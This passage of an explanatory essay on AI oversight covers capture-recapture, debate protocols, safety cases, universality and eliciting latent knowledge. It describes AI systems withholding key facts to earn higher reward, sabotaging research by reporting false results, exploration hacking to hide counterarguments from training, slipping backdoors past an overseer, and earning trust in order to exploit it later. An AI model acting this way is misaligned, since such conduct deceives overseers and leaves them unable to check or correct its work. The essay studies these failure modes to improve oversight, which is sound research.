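The estimate can fail even if the reviewers never communicate and have nothing in common, because some considerations are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 considerations, ten obvious and ten obscure, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each reviewer lists ten and 8.2 are on both lists, so the estimated total is about 12.2. The reviewers have found 11.8 between them, so the estimate implies that less than one remains, when 8.2 actually do, nearly all of them obscure.

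In general, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two reviewers' chances of finding a given consideration, with averages $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ over all $N$ considerations. If the reviewers otherwise work independently, the estimate will be close to

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p_1 \bar p_2}{\bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(p_1, p_2)}$$

When the same considerations tend to be easy for both reviewers to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, the covariance is 0.16, so the estimate is $20 \times 0.25/0.41 \approx 12.2$. The overseer cannot calculate the covariance because it depends on considerations that neither reviewer found.

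Studies of software inspections support this. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues favour models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. But even the best of these models occasionally gave wildly wrong estimates, and they point out that this makes it hard to trust any particular estimate.

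The most direct evidence from AI concerns records of what an agent did. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried to count the actions missing from several incomplete logs. In the main experiment, outages hit two logs at the same time. An estimate from those two logs alone gave a 95% confidence interval that contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then added a record of the final state of the system. This record had gaps of its own, because it missed actions that the agent later reversed or overwrote, but they were different gaps. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Technical problems had ruled out another 23 runs. Counting all of those as failures, the figure is 269 of 300.)

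In Theodoro's simulations, even a small overlap between what the logs missed and what the final state missed made the estimate unreliable. When the logs lost records of certain actions 20% more often, and the final state could not show those actions either, the interval contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an auditor could not have detected the problem from the result. Theodoro argues that the auditor has to examine how the logs are made to judge whether the method will work.

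Errors in the lists can also raise the estimate. Suppose the second hospital reviewer adds five imaginary considerations to the ten real ones, and the first reviewer mentions none of those five. The overlap is still six, but the second list now has 15 items, so the estimate rises from 20 to 30. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a rule for a related case. If one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the share of the other list that is correct. If half of the other list were correct, the estimate would be twice the true number. The overseer therefore has to remove errors before she counts, which requires the judgement she hoped the reviewers would provide.

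She also has to decide when two points are the same. "The site may flood" and "the generators are in the basement" could count as one consideration or two. In the peer-review data, 34.3% of reviewers' claims matched a claim from the other committee when the two could differ in level of detail, but only 11.9% did when the match had to be exact. A strict standard would have produced less overlap and therefore a higher estimate.

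Perhaps because of these difficulties, researchers have rarely used the method with AI reviewers. Theodoro cites two examples. Hirashima estimated how complete an AI security audit was by treating each of several ways of examining a web application as a separate catch. Kansal used AI judges to count mislabelled data, and the confidence intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than counting the errors found.

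### Does another reviewer help?

Another human reviewer usually finds issues that earlier reviewers missed. In the peer-review data, one reviewer raised 20% of the issues that all of a paper's reviewers together found, two raised 35%, four raised 60%, and six raised 83%. The sixth reviewer still added about three new issues per paper.

An overseer should be careful about combining such reviewers' points by vote, because if only one of five mentions the generators, a majority vote discards the point she most needed. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in conference reviewing, where the person summarising the reviews repeated 5.7% of the issues that only one reviewer had raised and 56.5% of those that three or more had raised. Correct issues were no more likely to be repeated than incorrect ones. Claims that both committees made were also no more likely to be correct than claims that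 only one made. For missing considerations, it is better to collect every point and assess each on its merits, though this takes longer.

Asking the same AI again helps less. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, combining 16 times as many attempts raised the share of correct items found to only about 80%, even though the model could see all the candidates. Voting did not make Fox and colleagues' judges accurate either, because most of them were close to guessing. A different model may add something new, but models learn from much of the same text, and all eight of Fox and colleagues' judge designs had trouble detecting omissions.

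Using a team of AIs can make matters worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

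With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The team was less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once an agent had noticed. Across five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because agents kept to their own part and left the whole to others. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was only three points, and this explanation fit less well.

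Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any part of it. The study tested only Claude models, and the agents were building something rather than looking for gaps in it. Still, the health authority could easily make the same mistake if it gave one AI the budget, another the ambulance routes, and a third the number of beds, because none of them would be responsible for the basement. It would be safer to give each reviewer the whole proposal, keep them from seeing each other's lists, and make one of them responsible for anything that falls outside the usual headings.

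The overseer can also choose reviewers who learn about the site in different ways, as Theodoro did by adding the final state to the logs. One AI might read the plans while another reads reports on past hospital failures. A maintenance engineer who walks through a similar building may notice something that no document mentions. If they independently arrive at the same list, she has better reason to believe it is nearly complete than if three AIs arrived at it after reading the same file.

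She can test for shared blind spots by planting gaps, much as Fox and colleagues did. She takes sound recommendations, removes one important consideration from each, and sees which reviewers notice. Suppose two reviewers each miss half of the gaps. If their errors are independent, about a quarter of the gaps should go unnoticed by both. If nearly half go unnoticed by both, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. But she can only plant gaps she already knows about, and the reviewers may do worse on the ones she has never imagined.

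## When an argument that survives challenge can be accepted

Planting gaps shows an overseer how often a reviewer speaks up when something is missing. She needs some estimate of this whenever she treats a reviewer's silence as evidence that nothing is missing. If she pays an able opponent to object to the riverside hospital and the opponent finds nothing serious, she can't conclude from that alone that the recommendation leaves out nothing important.

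Bayes' rule gives the strength of this inference:

$$\frac{P(\text{complete}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{incomplete}\mid\text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{complete})}{P(\text{incomplete})}\times\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{complete})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{incomplete})}$$

Suppose the overseer initially sees a 50% chance that the recommendation is complete, and the opponent never invents a serious objection. If the opponent would find a real omission 80% of the time, its silence raises that chance to 83%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 53%.

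Zhang, Foster and Sedoc measured something similar in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. One AI answered a multiple-choice question, and a second AI, the challenger, challenged the weakest part of the first AI's case until the challenger accepted or rejected the answer. An answer survived if the challenger accepted it and the first AI had never changed it. The table shows four pairings of AIs on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

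| Questions | Answers from | Challenges from | Right answers that survived | Wrong answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |

On the science questions, surviving Haiku's challenges was good evidence that Sonnet was right. On the harder exam, it was no evidence of this and perhaps a slight sign that Sonnet was wrong. Zhang and his co-authors suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. In the hospital example, an opponent without knowledge of backup power would have the same problem.

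### Rules that made silence count

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI built this inference into its debate rules in 2019. People debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. A debate went roughly as follows.

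1. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims.
2. Each may object to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together.
3. A debater who receives an objection either concedes it or contests it.
4. If any objections are contested, the next round is about one of them alone. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. The debate ends when no objection is in dispute, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

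If a debate ended early because nothing was in dispute, the rules required the judge to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that no other claim was open to an obvious and convincing objection. The judge also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and so could treat anything both debaters agreed on as true.

The team was "pretty sure" that judges should not really update in this way. Debaters object when doing so improves their chances of winning, whether or not they are right. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. The other debater should contest it only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding the point and carrying on. What a judge should infer from silence therefore depends on the debaters' strategies, which in turn depend on what the judge will infer.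 The disclosure games had the same circularity, but the buyer at least knew what the seller could have shown.

Under these rules, the judge would also treat a shared blind spot as agreement. If both AIs discuss the hospital only in terms of cost, travel time and capacity, the judge has to assume that no obvious objection to either case remains.

### True claims in a misleading frame

Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true, so the honest debater had no false claim to attack. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate criticising someone else's framework than when they presented their own, so the team had both sides make a positive case at the same time.

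Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a further fix, in which every round also includes the question of which answer is better given that round's claims. A debater can then accept all the claims and still dispute the conclusion.

Suppose an AI asks which site would bring the most patients within 30 minutes of a hospital per dollar spent. The riverside site wins, and every figure is correct. The added question lets an opponent reply that the figures don't settle the matter, because the hospital also has to keep working during a flood. The repair therefore allows an opponent to raise an omission in the debate, but only if the opponent thinks of it.

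Ambiguous words cause similar trouble. "The site is outside the flood zone" could mean that the federal map doesn't place it in the zone, or that water won't reach it. An AI could defend the claim in the first sense and then rely on it in the second. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later.

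### A flaw that nobody can find

None of these repairs dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know are flawed, though neither can find the flaw. Barnes came across one while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

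Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for producing such arguments. To defend a false conclusion $F$, the debater picks a related claim $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these two steps is false, because a true $A$ cannot imply a false conclusion, and a false $A$ implies anything under the usual rules of logic. But nobody knows which one is false. The debater then splits each step in the same way, using new claims. After ten rounds of splitting there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ steps, and exactly one is false.

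Suppose a judge has time to check 20 of these steps, chosen at random. Her chance of hitting the false one is

$$\frac{20}{1024} \approx 2\%$$

A sound argument would pass all 20 checks every time, and this flawed one passes them 98% of the time. If the overseer began with even odds that the argument was sound, passing the checks should raise her confidence only to 50.5%. She would have to check 512 steps for an even chance of finding the flaw. The opponent can't point her to the flaw, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

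If 100 of the 1,024 steps were false, 20 random checks would expose at least one about 87% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

If the judge instead let an opponent win by stating that there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent could defeat a sound argument the same way. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments for comparison, and these parts already had around 30 steps. The largest disagreement about any single step was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

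An opponent may therefore be able to predict a problem that it can't explain. An AI that has studied thousands of hospitals might correctly predict that the riverside site will fail in an emergency, without being able to name the cause. If the rules count only specific objections, that prediction never reaches the overseer.

### An opponent who states probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent a way to express this kind of doubt. One AI, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

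1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states how likely it thinks yes is. The prover receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then supports its view of that claim with a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, taking account of how the truth of one affects the others.
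4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference on average and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the opposite direction, the prover loses and the estimator gains.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to examine next, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly. The payoff then depends on the gap between the estimator's probability and the human's verdict.

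For example, suppose the estimator gives the riverside site a 60% chance of being suitable, and the prover calls this too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 85%, the prover gains 0.25 times that round's weight. The weights grow each round, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early cannot gain overall against an honest prover.

Now take the argument with 1,024 steps and one flaw, and suppose the prover splits it into four parts at a time, reaching single steps after five splits. The estimator rejects the conclusion. Since it knows only that one of the four parts is wrong, it gives each a 1/4 chance of being wrong. At the next level it gives each part a 1/16 chance, and it gives each single step a 1/1,024 chance. If the prover bets that the last step is sound, it will almost certainly win, but it wins only 1/1,024. In the rare case that it has landed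 on the flaw, it loses 1,023/1,024. Its average gain is

$$\frac{1023}{1024}\cdot\frac{1}{1024} - \frac{1}{1024}\cdot\frac{1023}{1024} = 0$$

So the obfuscated argument earns nothing on average, and the estimator never had to find the flaw.

The general result has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of levels in the argument, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable enough, earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator. And for every prover there is an estimator, needing only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

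$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be made small by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover that is wrong on a fifth of questions therefore earns at most 80% of the honest reward, plus $\eta$. The bound on the estimator's computing power rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the prover can offer only a few at a time.

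### Arguments that one failure can overturn

An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects the error.

Suppose a hospital site is suitable only if forty conditions all hold. If one condition chosen at random fails, the conclusion is certain to change, but each condition has only a 1/40 chance of being the one that fails, so $\rho$ is 40. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies support a drug, and $\rho$ is only 4 because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail to overturn the majority.

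Without stability, the estimator can defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting each of its parts. The protocol then fails to accept a true claim, which is safer than accepting a false one but doesn't help a health authority that has found a good site. Setting $\rho$ to 40 would restore the guarantee but slow training, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like $\rho^d$. With two levels, the drug needs 16 debates and the hospital needs 1,600, up to a constant factor.

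In Li and colleagues' protocol, a critic can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive. The protocol handles the same class of stable problems, and its guarantee holds in the worst case, whereas prover-estimator debate is reliable only on average over many questions.

### When neither AI mentions the generators

Prover-estimator debate addresses flaws in the prover's claims, but it gives the estimator no move for introducing a new consideration. The overseer could make the prover also defend the claim that cost, travel time and capacity settle the question. The estimator could then give that claim a low probability without naming anything specific. But a human verdict decides the final payoff. If the human hasn't thought of the generators either, and agrees that the three points are enough, the estimator loses reward for a justified doubt, so training would teach it to predict what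 the human will accept.

The mathematics has the same gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from a procedure that checks proofs using human judgements, and they assume that it accepts a proof of "yes" only when yes is correct. A procedure that approves the riverside site on the strength of cost, travel time and capacity does not meet that condition. It establishes only that the site does well on those three points. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI, but it still treats human judgements as the standard of correctness.

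If the procedure requires evidence about flooding, the protocol helps a lot, because a prover that knows about the generators earns more by answering "no" and explaining why than by defending the site. But someone has to include that requirement before the debate begins.

### Drawing requirements at random

In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's protocol, a person questions one AI with no opponent. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule of ten sessions has any conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes down every requirement. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and its room, which makes 10 requirements. No two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room, which makes two requirements for each of the 45 pairs. The total, $J$, is 100.

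In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each check exposes it with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the AI says. If any check fails, the organiser ends the review and rejects the schedule.

Passed checks add up as evidence. The organiser starts with a score of 1 and, after each pass, divides it by the highest probability with which a faulty schedule could have passed. Suppose the organiser carries out at least 90% of checks correctly. A faulty schedule then passes with probability at most $1 - 0.9/100 = 0.991$. The organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches 20, which takes 332 passes:

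$$\left(\frac{1}{0.991}\right)^{332} \approx 20.1$$

If the schedule is faulty, the score cannot grow on average, because the risk of failing a check cancels the gain from passing. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limits the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, even if the AI adapts its answers throughout.

Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be quicker than making 332 checks, and would settle the question if the organiser made no mistakes. Over 332 checks, an organiser who is 90% reliable will almost certainly make some mistakes, and any of them could lead to rejecting a sound schedule. If the organiser spends four-fifths of the rounds following up suspicious entries and one-fifth on random draws, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663.

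Random checks are far more efficient when each check is likely to catch an error anywhere. To test whether an AI has multiplied two large matrices correctly, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. Any mistake in the product shows up at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five correctly executed checks at most about 3% of the time. Nobody has a test like this for whether a recommendation has left something out.

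The organiser can write a complete list because the claim concerns only recorded times, speakers and rooms. But the requirements allow back-to-back sessions, so the schedule passes even if a speaker finishes in one building at 10:30 and starts in another at 10:30, with no time to get there.

For the hospital, suppose the overseer writes 100 requirements, none of which mentions the generators, and the riverside site meets them all. Every check passes, and after 332 of them she accepts the site. She is right that it meets the 100 requirements. But the chance of drawing the generators was zero in every round, so the 5% limit does not apply to the question she cares about. Let $u$ be the chance that her list includes at least one requirement that an unsuitable site would fail. Then

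$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{unsuitable}) \le 0.05\,u + (1 - u)$$

If $u$ is 90%, the limit is 14.5%. More checks can shrink the first term, but they can't bring the limit below 10%. To lower it further, the overseer needs a better list. She can estimate $u$ only by methods such as capture-recapture, which fail when reviewers miss the same considerations.

### What a safety case would have to assume

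A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a safety case that relied on debate would need. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results.

They treat debate as a shortcut for a process too large to run. The full process would develop every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges would decide every branch. The generators would come up somewhere in it, if any AI could think of them. A real debate follows a single branch, so its result matches that of the full process only if the debaters choose their arguments well.

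Exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying a strategy so that training will not reinforce it, could prevent this. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters who don't use certain good counterarguments because they don't want humans to know about them. If an AI never mentions generators in a debate, training cannot reward it for doing so, even if the judge would have valued the point. One proposed test holds one debater fixed and keeps training its opponent to beat it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Another test samples many attempts from a more trusted model to see whether better strategies exist. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap. Either test could miss an argument that the extra training or sampling fails to find.

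The sketch also depends on good human input. Judges' random errors should average out over training, but their systematic errors will not. If only a few judges fail to see why the generators matter, the others can still reward an AI for mentioning them, but if nearly all fail to see it, the AI learns to leave them out. Developers could test judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics. Good results there might not carry over to other subjects, though, and judges may share biases that nobody has noticed.

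Misleading framing also remains a problem. In the sketch, the AI's final research paper has to pass repeated debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that these debates might miss true but misleading claims, or poor framing. Repetition helps only with some errors. If each debate independently has an even chance of missing a false claim, ten debates will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the paper omits something that no debater would raise, all ten will miss the omission. The sketch's prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so an AI could use "flood zone" in different senses in different branches of its argument.

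Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques could support a strong argument of this kind. They also limit the sketch to settings where a few mistakes do little harm, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Choosing a hospital site falls outside the sketch on both counts, because one mistake could lead to deaths and the authority has to weigh safety against cost.

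## Universality: an overseer that knows whatever the AI knows

In all the methods so far, a rival, a critic or whoever wrote the list has to raise the missing point. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, has proposed a target for oversight that needs no list. Roughly, an oversight process is universal if its answers reflect everything the AI could be said to know. If the AI that recommends the riverside hospital has worked out that the generators would flood, a universal overseer would know this too and rate the site accordingly, even though nobody had told it to think about generators.

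### Informed oversight

The target is meant to solve a problem that Christiano calls informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* sets it out formally. An agent takes an action $y$, and the overseer rewards it with $R(y)$, an estimate of the action's true value $U(y)$. If the agent cannot predict any error in the estimate, it expects the highest reward from the action it thinks is best. But even an overseer who is smarter than the agent may not know what the agent found out while choosing $y$. Suppose an AI has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may be the better writer and still rate the story highly, because she has never seen the book and cannot search every book.

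She could reward the AI for explaining itself, but Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower her rating of the action. Suppose she would rate the riverside site 8 out of 10 if she didn't know about the generators and 3 if she did. She also adds up to 2 points for an informative explanation. The AI then gets at least 8 if it doesn't mention the generators and at most 5 if it does.

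With a universal overseer, the AI would gain nothing by keeping quiet. The argument is short.

1. The overseer rewards each recommendation with its best estimate of the true value.
2. The AI recommends the riverside site over the hilltop because the reward is higher, so the overseer must think the riverside site is better.
3. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the AI's, and over our own.
4. So we should also think the riverside site is better.

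Nobody has to predict which facts will matter. But the argument assumes that the AI picks whatever earns the most reward, and that it will behave the same way after training, when it may no longer be rewarded. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has summarised Christiano's work on universality, finds this the most convincing use of the idea. In his view, the whole problem of informed oversight is that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows.

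### Defining "better informed"

*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) defines universality in three steps. The overseer is a question-answering system $A$, such as a debate with a human judge, and the AI is a computation $C$.

The first step is to say what $A$ and $C$ each believe. Christiano takes $A$'s beliefs to be whatever it says when asked. $C$ might lie, or might not use language at all, so he counts every belief that some reasonable interpretation of $C$ would give it. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi, or turns. If we assume that it is trying to play like a human, the same moves show what it believes a human would do. The overseer's beliefs have to be at least as good as both sets.

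He then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to dominate another. It would be too much to require that the better-informed party is more accurate about everything. Someone who learns that the river is at a record height has good reason to expect a flood, and will be further from the truth than an ignorant neighbour if no flood comes. Christiano instead takes a particular viewpoint, such as ours, and considers whom we would trust. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for our expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for the AI's. The overseer dominates the AI if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

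$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

The overseer dominates the AI if, whatever we learn about what the overseer and the AI believe, our best guess about $X$ is still whatever we think the overseer's guess is. Suppose the overseer gives a 26% chance that the river will reach the basement within 30 years, and we learn that the AI's internal estimate is 60%. If the overseer dominates the AI, we stay at 26%. If learning the AI's estimate would move us to 50%, we must think the AI knows something about the river that the overseer doesn't, so the overseer doesn't dominate it.

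No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than it. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the AI and writes it as $A[C]$. The family of overseers is universal if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every $C$. In an idealised version, $A[C]$ depends only on how complex $C$ is, so a more complex AI might need a longer debate. In a practical version, the overseer can also look inside $C$, for example because the debaters share the AI's internal calculations. Christiano hopes $A[C]$ will need only slightly more computing power than $C$.

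### Knowledge that nobody put into words

The definition is demanding because an AI can know things without stating them anywhere. Christiano's example is a computation that searches simple programs for one that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs that program on a new image. The program it finds may respond to a particular curve that often appears in pictures of dogs. We can then say the computation believes the new image contains that curve. Since the program has worked well so far, we expect the belief to be accurate, and an overseer that ignored it would be worse informed than the AI.

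A universal overseer would also have to take into account a correct prediction that the AI cannot explain, like the one about the riverside site in the discussion of obfuscated arguments. It would have to consider whatever else the pattern behind that prediction implies about the site, too.

### Why expecting it might be enough

The definition means that we expect the overseer to be better informed, not that it is guaranteed to be. Christiano argues that this is enough to address the worry that motivates the work. Suppose $C$ proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If $A[C]$ dominates $C$, we expect $A[C]$ to know about any backdoor that would work. $C$ may still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on a silly-looking assumption that turns out to be true, but we have no reason to predict this. If a developer tries a thousand AIs and keeps the one that happens to fool the overseer,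 we can no longer call its success luck. To handle this case, Christiano treats the whole selection process as the computation that the overseer has to dominate.

Adam Shimi, who wrote a detailed explanation of the proposal, at first took it to mean that a risk doesn't matter as long as humans can't see it, and he strongly disagreed. He came to think the condition is much stronger, because it has to hold no matter what finite information we receive about the beliefs of the overseer and the AI. If it does, no investigation of those beliefs could convince us that the AI knew about a danger the overseer had missed. Shimi was still unsure whether this was enough.

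### Whose viewpoint, and which beliefs?

Christiano says he has no precise account of a "reasonable" interpretation. His rule of thumb is that the hard work must not happen in the interpretation. If a program answers "yes" to every question, for instance, it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It is less clear whether a program that simulates two people in a room, atom by atom, knows whether they are happy. The answer follows from the simulation, but somebody would have to extract it.

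The choice of viewpoint causes more trouble, because an overseer is universal from a person's viewpoint only if it knows every fact that person knows. Christiano notes that he could not consider a debate judged by someone else universal unless he believed the judge knew everything he knows. A health authority might therefore expect its overseer to be better informed than the AI, while an engineer who has seen the basement, and knows the overseer hasn't, would disagree. Christiano regards this dependence on viewpoint as a flaw in the definition and hopes a better one will avoid it, probably by defining justified belief directly. He says philosophers have long worked on this without enough success for his purposes.

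Shah points out a related gap. The definition depends on whom we would trust, so it doesn't rule out an overseer that has simply become very good at persuading us with invalid arguments.

### Reasoning that no human can follow

Christiano compares three ways an AI might reach its predictions. If it applies rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the overseer can follow the deductions, see that the rules explain the training data, and come to believe them. If it runs a physical simulation, the overseer also has to find out how the simulated atoms correspond to people and objects. Christiano worries most about the third kind, more alien computations that "just work". For example, a program might forecast the stock market by finding the matrix with the largest determinant that satisfies a long list of constraints, then reading off a single entry. The other entries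 may encode accurate beliefs about other things, but nothing in the program shows what they refer to. Christiano thinks a sufficiently careful reasoner could work it out, though he calls this argument speculative.

Alex Zhu, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, doubts that explicit reasoning can match such intuitions. HCH is an imaginary hierarchy of people in which each person answers a question by passing parts of it to others, and Christiano often uses it as a candidate for a universal overseer. Zhu's example is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was once given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to $n$, where $n$ is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house $x$ add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. This requires

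$$x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Anyone can check that $x = 204$ and $n = 288$ solve the puzzle, because both sides of the equation equal 41,616. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such puzzles, and said he had known at once that the answer would be a continued fraction. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims, but Zhu knows of none who has reasoned as he did. Zhu understands universality to require reproducing the intuition behind an answer, which is much harder than checking the answer.

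Another researcher, Wei Dai, guessed in reply that HCH would have to reverse-engineer Ramanujan's method, and that the work required might grow much faster than the size of the computation. Christiano has said that the overseer needs to know only the facts the AI knows, and may rely on an intuition simply because it has worked. This gets difficult when the intuition also implies facts that nobody can check, or when the AI gives true answers only to earn trust it will later exploit.

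No one yet has a method for achieving universality. Christiano suggests several candidates, including debate between perfect debaters and versions of HCH, but thinks none of the practical ones is plausibly universal without further mechanisms. Shimi calls universality an "open theory problem", meaning that researchers still need to find the right definition before they can try to meet it. He also notes that the proposal relies on every good heuristic having a fairly simple explanation, a conjecture he believes.

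### Getting a model to report what it knows

Two years later, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed a more concrete version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI must in some sense know this, or it could not have predicted the picture. The problem is how to get the AI to tell people what it knows.

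Human evaluators have made similar mistakes in practice. In a 2017 experiment, they watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball.

A "reporter", an added part of the AI that answers questions, can be trained on cases that people understand well, but two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator reports what the AI believes, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people cannot supply correct training answers for those cases. If people try and make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

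Christiano and colleagues then consider harder training cases, in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool another. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and uses one. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. If all 100 were equally likely to come to mind, an observer who thought of three would include the right one only 3% of the time. Because the operator provides the correct answers, a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer does badly in these cases. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses a person could think of would do well, but it would still fail when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

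Debate and similar methods might teach people those missing facts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works perfectly, but note that training a neural network to predict something may take much less compute than producing an explanation that humans can understand. They compare an AI that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the explanation takes far more compute, an overseer with a realistic amount of compute will know less than the AI. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

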